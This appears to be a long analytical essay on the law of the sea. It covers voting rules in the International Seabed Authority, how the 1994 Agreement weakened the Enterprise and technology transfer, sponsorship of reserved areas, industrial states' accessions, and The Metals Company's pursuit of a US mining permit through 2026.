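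Control over money moved further. Both the Assembly and the Council must base decisions with financial implications on recommendations from the Finance Committee. The committee has fifteen members, including at least one from each of groups A to D. Until the Authority can cover its administrative costs without members' contributions, the five largest contributors must also have seats. Because the committee needs consensus, any one of the five can prevent a recommendation.

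Under the 1982 rules, ten Council members could have blocked a budget, whereas now a single member of the Finance Committee may be able to. Rules for sharing revenue need the Finance Committee's recommendation, then consensus in the Council and approval by the Assembly, so one objector could block them in either the Committee or the Council. Wolfrum concluded that the Finance Committee, rather than the organs above it, held the power over financial decisions.

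His conclusion is a little too firm, because the Agreement describes the committee's authority in two ways. The section on decision-making requires decisions to be "based on" its recommendations, but the section on the Finance Committee requires the Assembly and the Council only to "take into account" them. A majority that wanted to act against the committee's recommendations would rely on the weaker wording, while the largest contributors would cite the stronger and could add that the Authority has no budget unless they pay.

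### The American draft of 1970

Voting by chamber was an American idea that predated the conference. In August 1970, the United States presented its draft convention to the UN committee on the seabed as a working paper. The National Petroleum Council's *Ocean Resources Under Ocean Floor Supplemental Report* (1971), by an oil-industry body that advised the US government, dates the draft to 3 August.

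The draft, which appears in the record of a U.S. Senate hearing, provided for a Council of 24. Six seats would go to the most industrially advanced parties. The Assembly would elect the other eighteen members, at least twelve of them developing countries. Every decision would need a majority of the whole Council and of each group, so it would take at least 14 votes, four from the six industrially advanced parties and ten from the eighteen elected members.

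Three industrial states or nine elected members could have blocked a decision by withholding their votes. The draft also let the Assembly approve a budget or return it to the Council, but not write its own, much as the Agreement does now. It went further than the Agreement on licences, which a commission of five to nine appointed experts would have issued without a Council vote.

The American draft reserved seats for industrially advanced states. The 1994 Agreement instead gives chambers to consumers, investors and exporters, so China and India have places in them. Blocking is also slightly harder, because three members must vote against a proposal rather than abstain. But a proposal now has to get past three small chambers instead of one.

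By the 1990s developing countries had accepted similar arrangements elsewhere. The International Fund for Agricultural Development, a UN agency that finances farming in poor countries, divided its 1,800 votes equally among developed countries, oil exporters and other developing countries. Wolfrum cited this and other examples to argue that the Authority's new system was an advance in international organisation rather than a privilege for the rich. He wrote that the groups have to cooperate because none can be overruled on a question of substance, and he recommended parts of the system as a model for other organisations.

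He also argued that the Agreement only sharpened mechanisms already in the 1982 text, and that the Authority could have made most of the changes through its own rules of procedure. He is right about the special interest groups and the division of work between the Council and the Assembly. His argument is hard to accept for the veto, because Article 161 fixed the majorities for each listed subject, and rules of procedure could not have allowed three states to defeat a proposal that the treaty let 27 states adopt.

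He praises cooperation but doesn't mention that failing to cooperate hurts some groups more than others. A veto is most useful to governments that prefer the existing position. If the Council adopts no policy on compensation, for example, the states that oppose paying it get what they want, and the exporters who need the money go without.

### Whether "dilution" is the right word

Each developing country still has one vote. Together they hold about the same share of the Council as they would have under the 1982 text, and they can still block its decisions. Their voting power was therefore not diluted in the company-law sense, in which a shareholder's percentage falls because the company has issued more shares.

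The word is fair in a looser sense, because developing countries' majority can accomplish less without industrial states. They lost the most power in the Assembly, which gave up its sole authority over general policy, and in amending Part XI. They lost less in the Council than critics of the Agreement sometimes imply, because the 1982 text already required consensus or some support from industrial states for most important decisions. But directing the Enterprise and recommending compensation for exporters were among the few things developing countries could have done there alone if they voted together. Both were central to their plans for redistribution, and since 1994 three investors have been able to block either.

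## The Enterprise and technology transfer

Voting control over the Enterprise was useful only if the Enterprise could mine. The 1982 Convention therefore gave it a surveyed site, funding from the states parties and a right to buy other miners' technology. The 1994 Agreement kept the site, ended the states' duty to fund the Enterprise and replaced the right to technology with a promise of cooperation. In 2026 the Enterprise had a staff of two and had never explored or mined anything.

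Thirteen Latin American and Caribbean states introduced the idea of the Enterprise in a 1971 working paper. They regarded mankind as the owner of the seabed and wanted it to take part directly in the mining, through a body acting as its agent. According to Egede and Charles, the states accepted that this body might not manage alone at first, and preferred that it enter joint ventures rather than issue licences. Eden Charles has since become the Enterprise's interim Director-General, so he is not a neutral judge of its importance.

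### Two sites from every applicant

The 1982 conference settled on a parallel system, in which states and companies would mine under contract and the Enterprise would mine alongside them. It supplied the Enterprise with sites in the way that two people share a cake when one cuts and the other chooses. The International Seabed Authority's *Consolidation of Part XI of the Convention and the Implementation Agreement* (2025) contains the procedure, which still applies to nodules:

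1. The applicant proposes an area large and rich enough for two mines, and divides it into two parts of equal estimated commercial value.
2. It gives the Authority its data on both parts, including maps, samples, and the abundance and metal content of the nodules.
3. The Authority has 45 days to choose which part to keep, and can take another 45 if it asks an independent expert to check the data.
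4. When the applicant signs a contract for the other part, the part that the Authority chose becomes a reserved area.
5. The Enterprise may decide at any time to mine the reserved area. If a developing state or a company it sponsors wants the area, the Enterprise has to decide within a reasonable time, and the other applicant can proceed only if the Enterprise declines.

An applicant does not know which part it will keep, so it has good reason to divide the area fairly. The applicant also pays for surveys of both parts, which saves the Enterprise years of work at sea. Applicants for a reserved area do not have to offer a second site.

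The procedure works less well for sulphides and crusts, because these deposits are three-dimensional and an applicant might have to drill to show that two sites were worth the same. The Authority's rules for these minerals therefore let an applicant offer the Enterprise a stake of at least 20 per cent in a future joint venture instead of a site. Jaeckel, Ardron and Gjerde, in *Sharing benefits of the common heritage of mankind*, reported that nine of the first ten contractors had offered the stake. They thought it might bring in money sooner, because a tenth of the venture would rank equally with the contractor's own share from the start of mining. But nobody learns to mine by holding a stake, and they warned that the Enterprise could become a silent partner.

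### Money and technology in the 1982 text

Annex IV of the Convention obliged the parties to fund one complete mine, including the transport, processing and sale of the metal. If this had cost $1 billion, the parties would have lent the Enterprise $500 million without interest, each in proportion to its share of the UN budget. The Enterprise would have borrowed the other $500 million commercially, and the parties would have guaranteed that debt in the same proportions. The United States, whose share was 25 per cent, would have lent $125 million and guaranteed another $125 million. The Enterprise had to repay commercial lenders first, so if the mine had failed, the parties would have lost their own loans before the banks lost anything.

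This plan for funding the Enterprise depended on the industrial states joining. If the states that joined had together paid only a tenth of the UN budget, they would have owed the Enterprise $50 million in loans and $50 million in guarantees, leaving it $900 million short. The Assembly was to deal with any shortfall by consensus, so a single member could have stopped developing countries from using their majority there to make up the money.

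Under article 5 of Annex III, each contractor had to promise to license to the Enterprise the technology it used in the Area, on fair and reasonable commercial terms, whenever the Authority asked. The Authority could ask only if the Enterprise had found that it could not buy equally good technology on the open market. "Technology" meant designs, manuals, training and technical advice as well as equipment.

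The rule was harsher for equipment the contractor did not own. If the equipment was not generally on sale, the contractor could use it only with the owner's written assurance that the Enterprise could have it too. A sonar manufacturer that also supplied navies might well have refused to give that assurance, and the contractor could not then have used its sonar.

Developing states had a narrower claim. A developing state could ask a contractor for technology only to mine the reserved area that the same contractor had given up. It could not pass the technology to a third country, and it had no claim if the Enterprise had already asked that contractor.

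Either side could take a dispute over price to commercial arbitration, and a contractor whose offer was inadequate had 45 days to improve it. The promises remained in contracts until ten years after the Enterprise began commercial production. Malone's "forced sale" and Engo's licence on fair terms were both accurate descriptions, since the seller could not refuse but the price was commercial.

The contractor's promise was also limited to technology used for "activities in the Area", which the Convention defines as exploration and exploitation, separate from processing. It therefore seems not to have covered onshore plants that extract nickel and cobalt from nodules. For processing, the Enterprise would have relied on a weaker clause, which let the Council or the Assembly convene the states that had the technology and required those states to make it available.

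### What the 1994 Agreement changed

The table compares the two texts, using the Centre for International Law's copy of the Agreement.

| Subject | 1982 text | 1994 Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Money for the first mine | Parties lend half and guarantee the rest | Parties owe nothing |
| First operations | Alone or with partners | Joint ventures only |
| Management | Its own board and Director-General | The Authority's Secretariat, until the Council directs otherwise |
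| Obligations | Plans of work without a contract | A contract, and the same obligations as other contractors |
| Reserved areas | No time limit | The contractor that gave up the site has first refusal on a joint venture there, and may apply for the site itself after 15 years |
| Technology | Contractors must license it if the market does not supply it | The Enterprise buys it on the market or gets it through a joint venture |

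The requirement that the Enterprise begin with joint ventures resembled what the Latin American states had proposed in 1971. But they had expected the Authority to have bargaining power in such ventures, and the 1994 Agreement removed most of it. The Enterprise could no longer threaten to mine alone with the parties' money, or demand a technology licence from a company that refused to be its partner.

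Under the new rules, the Authority may ask contractors and their sponsoring states to help the Enterprise or a developing state that cannot find the technology it needs. Governments promise to cooperate "fully and effectively" and to ensure that their contractors do too. This obliges them to help the buyer acquire technology on commercial terms, with protection for patents and other intellectual property, but it does not require any company to sell.

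No contractor can yet use the 15-year rule to reclaim a site. The 15 years run from when the site is reserved or when the Enterprise starts to work independently, whichever is later, and the Enterprise has not yet done so.

The Council decides whether the Enterprise becomes independent. It must consider the question when it approves the first plan to mine or receives an application for a joint venture with the Enterprise. If joint ventures accord with "sound commercial principles", a phrase neither treaty defines, the Council must then direct the Enterprise to operate on its own. That directive is an ordinary decision of substance, so three investors can block it.

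The Enterprise may still accept voluntary contributions and keep income from its operations. The International Seabed Authority's *Report on activities related to the Enterprise* (2025) describes this income as the most promising source of funds in theory. But the Enterprise cannot earn any until a partner pays for the first mine.

### The search for a partner

Nautilus Minerals, a Canadian company, proposed a joint venture with the Enterprise in October 2012. The company wanted to develop eight blocks of reserved area in the Clarion-Clipperton Zone, according to the International Seabed Authority's *Proposal for a joint venture operation with the Enterprise* (2013). The Council discussed the offer in July 2013 and agreed on a response that included a request for a study of the issues, as the Authority announced at the time. No joint venture followed.

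Poland made the next proposal. In August 2018 the Authority hired a special representative for the Enterprise, who reported on the Polish plan that December (International Seabed Authority, *Letter dated 17 December 2018 from the Special Representative of the Secretary-General*, 2019). When the Council discussed it, delegates asked about benefit-sharing, transparency, liability and environmental protection, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin. That plan did not lead to a joint venture either.

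IISD, which publishes the Bulletin, reported that the Council created a post of interim Director-General in the summer of 2023. A member of the Secretariat had held the title before, but the Enterprise now had someone to speak for it in negotiations. Charles took up the post on 20 January 2024 and wrote to contractors and their sponsoring states. He started with an advantage, because 11 contractors had by then promised the Enterprise a stake in a future venture. Many replied that they saw possibilities later on, and some worried that the Authority still had no regulations for mining.

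A year later, Charles was still looking for a joint-venture partner. The International Seabed Authority's *Report on activities related to the Enterprise* (2026) mentions "very encouraging discussions" with an unnamed entity. The partner would supply the capital and technology and train the Enterprise's staff, while the Enterprise would contribute reserved areas. Charles had also shown contractors a draft joint-venture agreement, for discussion only, at a meeting in Goa in September 2025.

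The Council debated this report on 20 July 2026. Most speakers praised the work but disagreed on how fast to go. France considered some of the steps towards making the Enterprise operational premature. Russia and India pointed out that nobody had defined "sound commercial principles", and China said the mining regulations had to come first. The African Group asked for a clear roadmap and for information about the possible partners, and Ghana and Nigeria appealed to donors for money and technical help. The Council took note of the report without committing itself to any action.

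Reserved areas are the one asset the Enterprise can offer, and it may be losing some of them. Charles told the Council that about 80,000 square kilometres of them overlapped with applications made outside the Convention, a route that The Metals Company has taken in the United States. The African Group, Russia, China, Monaco and others shared his concern. A licence issued outside the Convention would not cancel the reservation among parties to the Convention, but the site would be worth little to the Enterprise once another company had removed the nodules.

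The Enterprise has also given up sites within the Authority's system. In January 2025 the company Impossible Metals told Charles that it was interested in a joint venture. On 8 September Impossible Metals Bahrain, sponsored by Bahrain, applied to explore 74,761 square kilometres of reserved areas (International Seabed Authority, 2025). The Enterprise had the first claim to these areas, but Charles told the Secretary-General the next day that he had no objection. The Legal and Technical Commission was still examining the application in 2026.

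The Enterprise, with two employees, could hardly have said that it intended to explore the reserved area itself. Under the Convention, developing states are also meant to have reserved areas that the Enterprise does not want. But the episode suggests why the Enterprise has difficulty finding partners. A company that wants a reserved area can negotiate privately with one sponsoring government, or it can propose a joint venture whose terms 36 governments will examine. Nautilus had tried both routes and obtained a contract only through sponsorship.

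### Foreign companies in reserved areas

Nauru and Tonga were the first developing states to sponsor companies in reserved areas, and Nautilus was behind both 2008 applications. Jaeckel and her colleagues traced the first six applicants to win approval for such areas.

| Sponsor | Who held or was to hold the contract | Outside involvement |
|---|---|---|
| Nauru | Nauru Ocean Resources | First Nautilus, then DeepGreen, which later became The Metals Company |
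| Tonga | Tonga Offshore Mining | A Nautilus subsidiary |
| Kiribati | A state enterprise | South Korea had given up the site |
| Singapore | Ocean Mineral Singapore, part of the Keppel group | A British subsidiary of Lockheed Martin had given up the site and was invited to take a minority share |
| Cook Islands | A state enterprise | The Belgian company G-TEC had given up the site and was involved in the project |
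| China | China Minmetals | Chinese, Russian and eastern European contractors, with Cuba, had given up the sites |

Supporters of sponsorship regard it as a way for developing countries to take part in seabed mining. In its *Application for Approval of a Plan of Work for Exploration*, Tonga Offshore Mining promised to set an example that other developing nations could follow. Tonga had no mining ships and could not have paid for an exploration programme, so a foreign investor was its only practical way into the industry. Sponsorship also gives a small government legal standing that it would otherwise lack. In June 2021 Nauru used its position as a sponsor to trigger the two-year deadline for mining regulations. The other members had to respond, which gave Nauru an influence over the timetable that few states of its size have in an international organisation.

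The opposing argument concerns who owns the company. A sponsored company may apply for a reserved area only if its sponsor or another developing state effectively controls it. Tonga Offshore Mining was registered in Tonga but belonged to a Canadian company, so it qualifies only if control means registration and regulation rather than ownership. The Authority approved its application, but members were still discussing the meaning of effective control in July 2026, when the Netherlands asked for a standard to be set before the Council considered any plan to mine.

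Sponsorship agreements are confidential, so citizens cannot check what their state receives for sponsoring a mining company. Jaeckel and colleagues found no minimum standards for what the state should receive. If the company causes damage, the state can be liable unless it has passed and enforced adequate laws.

The company can also change its plans. In June 2025 The Metals Company revised its agreement with Nauru, and its chief executive, Gerard Barron, promised "real benefits to Nauruans". About two weeks earlier, according to the New Zealand news site Scoop, the company had confirmed that it would apply for a commercial licence only under American law. Greenpeace told the Council in 2026 that data collected under the Nauru-sponsored contract had informed the American applications. If so, data from a site set aside for developing countries helped the company prepare a project outside the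 Authority.

The two-site system is a further reason for doubt, because its fairness depended on the applicant losing one of the two halves. In the Singapore and Cook Islands cases, the company that had given up a site regained an interest in it through the sponsorship of a developing country. Such a company may be the best available partner, since it knows the deposit better than anyone, but its return means that dividing the area protects developing countries less than it appears to.

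These contracts give sponsoring states only limited participation. Sponsors gain influence at the Authority and probably some income, but there is little evidence that Nauru or Tonga has gained the ability to mine. China clearly has much of that ability, but its state contractor was already exploring before China Minmetals obtained a reserved area. The African Group has also argued that most developing countries can take part only through the Enterprise, because developing countries far outnumber the companies looking for a sponsor.

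### Contractor training

Annex III, article 15, requires each contractor to train people from the Authority and from developing states, and to include them in all the activities that its contract covers. The 1994 Agreement did not change this duty, which is now the only direct obligation on a contractor to pass on know-how. The duty applies without a Council vote or a finding that the market has failed.

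The training reaches individuals, however, and training geologists is not enough to give a country a mining industry. In a 2019 submission that Egede and Charles quote, the African Group complained that the Authority might be missing chances to make the training last and to reach more people, and it wanted developing countries to help design the courses. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin reported that in July 2026 the Group asked for an assessment of the long-term results, including who had benefited and whether their institutions had, and that Tonga raised problems with the selection of candidates. These requests suggest that the Authority knows more about how many places contractors offer than about what happens to the trainees afterwards.

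The training also depends on how much work contractors do at sea. The Legal and Technical Commission told the same session that many contractors were spending far less than planned, which the contractors blamed on the missing regulations. If exploration slows, trainees will probably see less of that work.

### Whether a funded Enterprise would have mined

If the 1982 terms had survived and the industrial states had joined, the Enterprise would have had enough money for a mine. It probably still would not have had a working mine by 2026, because contractors with ample money and technology do not have one. The International Seabed Authority reports that, early in 2026, its Legal and Technical Commission recommended extending the exploration contracts of South Korea, the main Russian and Chinese contractors, and Interoceanmetal, a consortium of six mostly eastern European states. All of them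 have government backing and are still exploring.

The Enterprise's right to contractors' technology would not have closed the gap. The right covered only technology that contractors were using in the Area, and no contractor has used a commercial mining system there. The Enterprise could have licensed survey methods and prototypes, but it would have had to develop them into a working mine itself, at the same risk as any contractor.

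Papua New Guinea's experience is the nearest thing to a test. In 2014 a company acting for the state paid $113 million for 15 per cent of Solwara 1, a Nautilus project to mine sulphides in the country's own waters (Lazenby 2014, *Nautilus receives PNG funds from escrow, forms Solwara 1 JV*). The Authority had no say there, and no foreign government had a veto. Four years later Nautilus was still negotiating with outside investors to pay for its mining ship (Cuddihy, *Nautilus provides corporate update on its operations*). The case involved one company and a different kind of deposit, so it cannot settle the question, but it shows that a developing country could have public money, a licensed site and an experienced partner and still wait years for a mine.

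The Enterprise might have done worse if it had rushed to build in the 1990s. It would have borrowed half the cost while metal prices were low, and its members, most of them poor, would have had to repay the loans they had guaranteed if it defaulted.

The Enterprise would not have had to rush, however. Under Annex IV, the parties would have deposited promissory notes, which the Enterprise would have cashed only as it needed the money. A cautious board could have drawn enough to explore a site, hire engineers and test equipment, and then waited for better prices, much as South Korea and China have done. By 2026 it would have earned nothing, but it would have had trained staff, its own data and some idea of what a partner's offer was worth.

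Those assets would be useful now. Charles's 2026 report cites a forecast that the nickel market will move from a surplus of 283,000 tons in 2025 to a small deficit in 2026. His potential partners complain about missing regulations rather than a lack of demand. The 1994 negotiators could have cancelled the duty to pay for a mine and kept a much smaller one to pay for exploration. Industrial governments might have refused even that, but the cost would have been modest, and the Enterprise could have entered today's negotiations with more to offer than its sites.

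## Whether the concessions brought the industrial states in

Defenders of the 1994 Agreement argued that a common heritage was worth little without the states that could mine it, so developing countries should give up some control to bring those states in. Nearly all the industrial states joined within a few years. The United States stayed out, and in 2025 it began to promote mining of the international seabed under its own law.

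### Accessions after 1994

The Convention had 61 parties in July 1994, about 130 by the end of 1998 and 172 in 2026. Australia joined on 5 October 1994 and Germany on 14 October, both before the Convention entered into force.

| Party | Vote in 1982 | Signed the Convention | Joined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | Abstained (West Germany) | Never | 14 October 1994 |
| Italy | Abstained | 1984 | 13 January 1995 |
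| France | For | 1982 | 11 April 1996 |
| Japan | For | 1983 | 20 June 1996 |
| Netherlands | Abstained | 1982 | 28 June 1996 |
| Russia | Abstained (Soviet Union) | 1982 | 12 March 1997 |
| United Kingdom | Abstained | Never | 25 July 1997 |
| European Community | No vote | 1984 | 1 April 1998 |
| Belgium | Abstained | 1984 | 13 November 1998 |
| Canada | For | 1982 | 7 November 2003 |
| United States | Against | Never | Not a party |

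The Agreement needed the consent of five developed pioneer investors to take effect, and the Netherlands became the fifth to ratify it, after Germany, Italy, France and Japan. It took effect a month later, on 28 July 1996. Russia, Britain, Belgium, Canada and the United States had still not ratified it by that date, much as Iran's delegate had feared.

All 17 states that abstained on the Convention in 1982 have since joined, either themselves or through a successor state, although Thailand did not join until 2011. None of the four states that voted against it has joined. Turkey and Venezuela objected mainly to the Convention's rules on maritime boundaries, which the Agreement did not change, so the four states' absence is not entirely a failure of the Agreement.

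The new members also left the United States without partners for its alternative to the treaty. By November 1998 the seven other governments in the 1984 mutual-recognition agreement had all joined the Convention, and so had promised not to recognise claims made outside it.

### Whether they would have joined anyway

The industrial states' change of position is hard to explain without the Agreement. For almost ten years after the signing deadline in December 1984, hardly any of them ratified the Convention, although France, Japan and Canada had voted for it and most of the others had signed it. These states might eventually have ratified the original text, but a signature does not commit a government to ratify. Germany and Britain had refused even to sign, yet Germany joined eleven weeks after the General Assembly adopted the Agreement, and Britain within three years.

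The Convention entered into force in the same year as the Agreement, which gave governments another reason to join, since those that stayed out would have had no vote in the new Authority and no say in its first rules. Another 60 parties joined between 1995 and 1998. More than half were developing countries, most of which had never asked for a veto for investors. Some may have welcomed the lower costs or wanted to belong to a treaty that almost everyone was joining. Canada voted for the Convention in 1982 but waited nine years after the Agreement to ratify, so it must have had other considerations too.

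France and Japan would probably have joined eventually without the concessions. Germany and Britain are the best evidence that the concessions mattered, but governments had to accept or reject the Agreement as a whole, so it is unclear which concessions were necessary. Ending compulsory loans, production limits and forced licences might have been enough for Germany and Britain, or they might have insisted on the three-vote veto as well.

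### The American signature and the Senate

The United States signed the Agreement on 29 July 1994, the day after its adoption. It could not become a party without joining the Convention, but it could apply the Agreement provisionally and take part in the Authority as a provisional member. It sat with Japan, Russia and the United Kingdom in group A of the first Council, elected in 1996. The United States lost its seat when provisional membership expired in November 1998.

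President Bill Clinton had sent both treaties to the Senate in October 1994. In his message and the accompanying papers, the administration told senators that the Agreement met American objections to Part XI. It also said the Agreement gave the United States, and others with major interests at stake, adequate influence over mining decisions. It cited the guaranteed Council seat and the need for consensus among the largest contributors on financial matters.

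The claim about the Council was fair at the time. In the 1996 Council, the United States could have blocked a decision with the votes of two allies, Japan and Britain. With the 2026 membership, it would need China's or Russia's vote. Its power over financial decisions, through the Finance Committee, would not have depended on allies.

Republicans won control of the Senate a month after Clinton's message. Jesse Helms, the new chairman of the Foreign Relations Committee, held no hearings on the Convention. Under later chairmen the committee approved it twice, unanimously in 2004 and by 17 votes to 4 in October 2007. President George W. Bush had urged the Senate to act five months before the second vote. The full Senate did not vote either time. In 2012 the secretaries of state and defence and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff testified for ratification, but 34 senators pledged to vote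 against it, which ended that attempt.

The concessions therefore satisfied presidents of both parties but did not win the two-thirds Senate majority needed for ratification. Developing countries had negotiated with an administration that could not guarantee ratification, and the Agreement could enter into force without US ratification.

### The seat reserved for the largest economy

The Agreement still reserves a Council seat for the United States. One of the four places in group A goes to the state that had the largest economy when the Convention entered into force on 16 November 1994, if that state wants it. The place will therefore stay reserved for the United States even if another country's economy becomes larger.

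Other states use the United States' place on the Council while it remains outside the Authority. In July 2026 the Assembly elected Italy and Russia to group A for 2027 to 2030. Italy will hand its seat to Norway for 2027 and, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin, would give the seat to the United States if it joined the Authority. Members lose little by keeping the place open until then, and they have done so for the 28 years since the Americans left the Council.

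### Executive Order 14285 and the American applications

In late March 2025, while the Council was meeting in Kingston, The Metals Company announced that its American subsidiary would apply to mine under the Deep Seabed Hard Mineral Resources Act of 1980. Carvalho, the Authority's Secretary-General, replied that any unilateral mining would violate international law.

President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14285, "Unleashing America's Offshore Critical Minerals and Resources", on 24 April. It told federal agencies to speed up permits for mining on the American continental shelf and addressed how they should issue licences for areas beyond any country's jurisdiction. The order aimed to make the United States less dependent on rival countries for minerals.

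The National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), the federal agency for oceans and weather, runs the licensing system. The system had been almost dormant. In July 2026, NOAA's *Deep Seabed Hard Minerals Mining* listed only two exploration licences, both issued in 1984 and now held by Lockheed Martin, and no permits for commercial mining. The Metals Company's applications then moved through it as follows:

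- July 2025: the company files two amended applications, A and B, for exploration licences in the Clarion-Clipperton Zone. NOAA later finds both complete and schedules public hearings for January (Federal Register's *Deep Seabed Mining* (2025)).
- 21 January 2026: NOAA changes its rules so that a company can apply for an exploration licence and a mining permit together. Until then a company had to hold the licence first.
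- 19 March 2026: the company replaces application A with a combined application for the same area.
- 28 April 2026: NOAA finds that the combined application contains the required information, a decision that WorkBoat, a trade publication, distinguished from approval.
- 19 August 2026: NOAA opens 60 days of public comment and announces a hearing for 13 October (NOAA's *Deep Seabed Mining* (2026)).
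- 9 November 2026: the company says it expects a decision on the licence and the mining permit by mid-December. Its shares rise 13 per cent that morning (Marine Technology News' *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month* (2026)).

The decision was still pending in early December. The combined procedure suits this company well. When NOAA explained its new rule, it said it had foreseen in the 1980s that later entrants might use earlier explorers' work and need to explore less themselves. The Metals Company's other subsidiaries had explored under contracts with the Authority, and Mongabay reported that the American applications covered many of the same areas.

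In August, while NOAA was reviewing the applications, *NOAA to study environmental effects of deep-sea mining* (Stevenson 2026) reported that the agency planned to analyse how exploration might affect the environment.

On 30 September two conservation groups sued NOAA in an American court for certifying one of the company's exploration applications, a further stage in the review. They argue that the agency broke the 1980 Act by withholding studies of the environmental effects and information on whether the company qualifies for a licence, according to *Lawsuit Challenges Trump Administration Greenlighting of International Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Permit* (2026) by the Center for Biological Diversity, one of the plaintiffs. The claim concerns procedure, so a victory might only force NOAA to publish the material and repeat the certification.

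Other companies are following. On 4 December, Vancouver-based Deep Sea Minerals Corp. (2026) announced that NOAA had also found its exploration application fully compliant.

### The inquiry and the cases against the Authority

The Authority has no power over NOAA, but it has contracts with two subsidiaries of The Metals Company, Nauru Ocean Resources (NORI) and Tonga Offshore Mining (TOML). In July 2025 the Council asked the Legal and Technical Commission to look into possible breaches by contractors. The applicant in the United States is a third subsidiary, which has no contract with the Authority. The difficult legal question is therefore whether NORI or TOML can be in breach because of a sister company's actions.

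On 15 January 2026 the Secretary-General wrote to 21 contractors to ask about any possible non-compliance with their duties to act within the Convention's legal framework and to accept the Authority's control. According to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin, all replied that they had nothing to report. Two added that the request was unlawful because the Legal and Technical Commission already had a procedure for monitoring contractors.

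NORI and TOML sued the Authority in the Seabed Disputes Chamber in June. NORI alleged a breach of due process and wanted the Chamber to stop the Authority from cancelling its exploration contract, which was about to expire (Agence France-Presse, *Deep-sea mining firm TMC sues international regulator*, Terra Daily). These were the Chamber's first contentious cases (Antsygina, *The Order That Changed More Than It Granted*).

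The companies asked the court to suspend the inquiry through provisional measures, which are temporary orders that protect a party's rights until judgment. On 18 July the court issued an order in each case. In NORI's case the judges unanimously required the Authority to follow its legal framework, including due process, in both the inquiry and the decision on extending the contract (ITLOS's *Nauru Ocean Resources Inc v International Seabed Authority* (2026)). The Authority also had to tell NORI how the inquiry would work, and both sides had to avoid aggravating the dispute. But the court let the inquiry continue (Hong's *Before Exploitation Begins* (2026)).

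Both sides could therefore welcome the result. The Metals Company (2026) called the orders important for the rule of law and stressed that investors had expected a predictable system, which Malone had also asked for in 1982. The International Seabed Authority's *Statement on the Orders Delivered by the Seabed Disputes Chamber* emphasised that the orders did not prejudge the merits, on which the Chamber has not yet ruled. EJIL: Talk!'s *Institutional Discretion, Due Process and the Common Heritage of Humankind* (2026), a legal analysis, describes the cases as the first judicial test of how much discretion the Authority has in supervising contractors.

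The orders will probably slow the inquiry. The Council told the Legal and Technical Commission to give the contractors the required information by the end of the second part of its 2027 session. That deadline is at least half a year after The Metals Company expects NOAA's decision. In the meantime, the Council extended NORI's contract.

NORI's lawsuit is also evidence that membership in the Authority has value. NORI sued to protect a contract with the Authority even though its parent company was already seeking an American permit. A miner holding both would have much of the title that neither system could provide alone in the 1980s. But the contract is also a fallback if NOAA refuses the permit or a later president changes policy, so the suit does not prove that the company considers the American permit inadequate.

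### The advisory opinion

The Seabed Disputes Chamber can also give advisory opinions, which do not bind states but can clarify the law. At the end of July 2026 the Secretary-General submitted to the Assembly a draft request for an opinion on three questions. One was whether the ban on appropriating the seabed has become customary law, which could make it apply to states outside the Convention. The other two concerned what members must do to avoid recognising claims to the Area or rights in minerals taken from it.

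The last of these might matter most to a mining company. The United States could ignore an opinion about its own duties, but the company might want to process or sell its metal in a member state. If members had to treat the nodules as unlawfully taken, the company would have fewer potential customers.

Most speakers supported requesting an opinion in principle but thought this request premature. Singapore complained that the papers had arrived too late for members to refine the questions, and Argentina feared that the questions were too broad. Australia said members had not yet discussed whether they needed an opinion. Russia backed the request. China backed it in principle and wanted to ask directly whether a state outside the Convention breaks international law by acting alone in the Area.

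Many governments also wanted the Council to consider the matter first. The Authority's legal counsel told them that the Assembly could decide for itself, because the Convention lets either organ ask for an opinion. But the 1994 Agreement requires a Council recommendation on any matter for which the Council also has competence, so a government could use the same fact to argue that the Assembly needed one. On that reading, three members of one of the Council's small chambers could block the request. The Assembly did not decide whether it needed a recommendation. It found no consensus, asked Malta to coordinate work on the questions and postponed the subject to 2027.

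The United States attended as an observer. Its delegates said that Part XI is a contract that binds only its parties, so the older freedom of the high seas still allows Americans to mine. They also complained about delay and called for workable regulations to be completed soon.

Mining regulations need consensus in the Council, as they did under the 1982 text. France and Germany support a moratorium or precautionary pause, while Nauru and Uganda want the rules finished so that mining can begin. The delay therefore does not come mainly from the kind of majority Reagan feared. The 1994 Agreement protected industrial states against developing countries, but the United States now objects to a system in which some industrial states are reluctant to mine.

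### Success with all but one, or failure with the most important

The number of members is one reason to call the concessions a success. Another is that every major industrial power except the United States has accepted that its companies need a contract with the Authority. In the 1980s the United States had seven partners in a rival system, but in July 2026 members of the Authority, including those former partners, reaffirmed its exclusive right to regulate mining in the Area. A company can still obtain an American permit, but no member state has to recognise its claim.

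Critics can reply that the United States mattered more than the other industrial states. It had led the opposition, and the Agreement met nearly all of Reagan's stated demands. Developing countries cannot easily take back their concessions, because any amendment to Part XI needs consensus in the Council. The American absence did them little harm for thirty years because nobody was mining. If NOAA issues a permit and the company finds banks and buyers, the United States, the world's largest economy, will be able to take minerals from the Area without the Authority's consent, which the compromise was supposed to prevent. The rise in the company's share price suggests that some investors think an American permit is worth having even without wider recognition.

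The record suggests that the concessions succeeded, at least up to 2025. Developing countries could not necessarily have conceded much less if they had known that the United States would stay out. The terms designed specifically for the Americans, such as the reserved seat and the special treatment of companies licensed under American law, were relatively minor. The major concessions were on the Enterprise, technology, production limits and the review conference, and the other industrial states had also given the clauses on these subjects as reasons for not ratifying.

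## What developing countries have gained since 1994

No developing country had received any revenue from the Area by late 2026, because nobody had mined there. Since 1994 these countries have had some influence over who runs the Authority and how quickly it writes its mining rules, but they have rarely used their votes to gain that influence.

### Consensus in the Council

The Council of the International Seabed Authority is not known to have decided any question of substance by a formal vote. Its rules of procedure require consensus for some decisions and provide for voting on others, but under the 1994 Agreement the Council may vote only after it has exhausted all efforts to reach consensus. It may also postpone a decision to allow more negotiation, and it often does. It has repeatedly enlarged the Legal and Technical Commission, from 15 members to 41, rather than choose between governments'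 candidates.

The Council's habit of deciding by consensus gives small developing states more power in practice than the voting rules do. To block a decision in a vote, Costa Rica would need ten allies in the developing states' chamber or twelve across the Council. When the Council insists on consensus, Costa Rica can hold up the decision alone.

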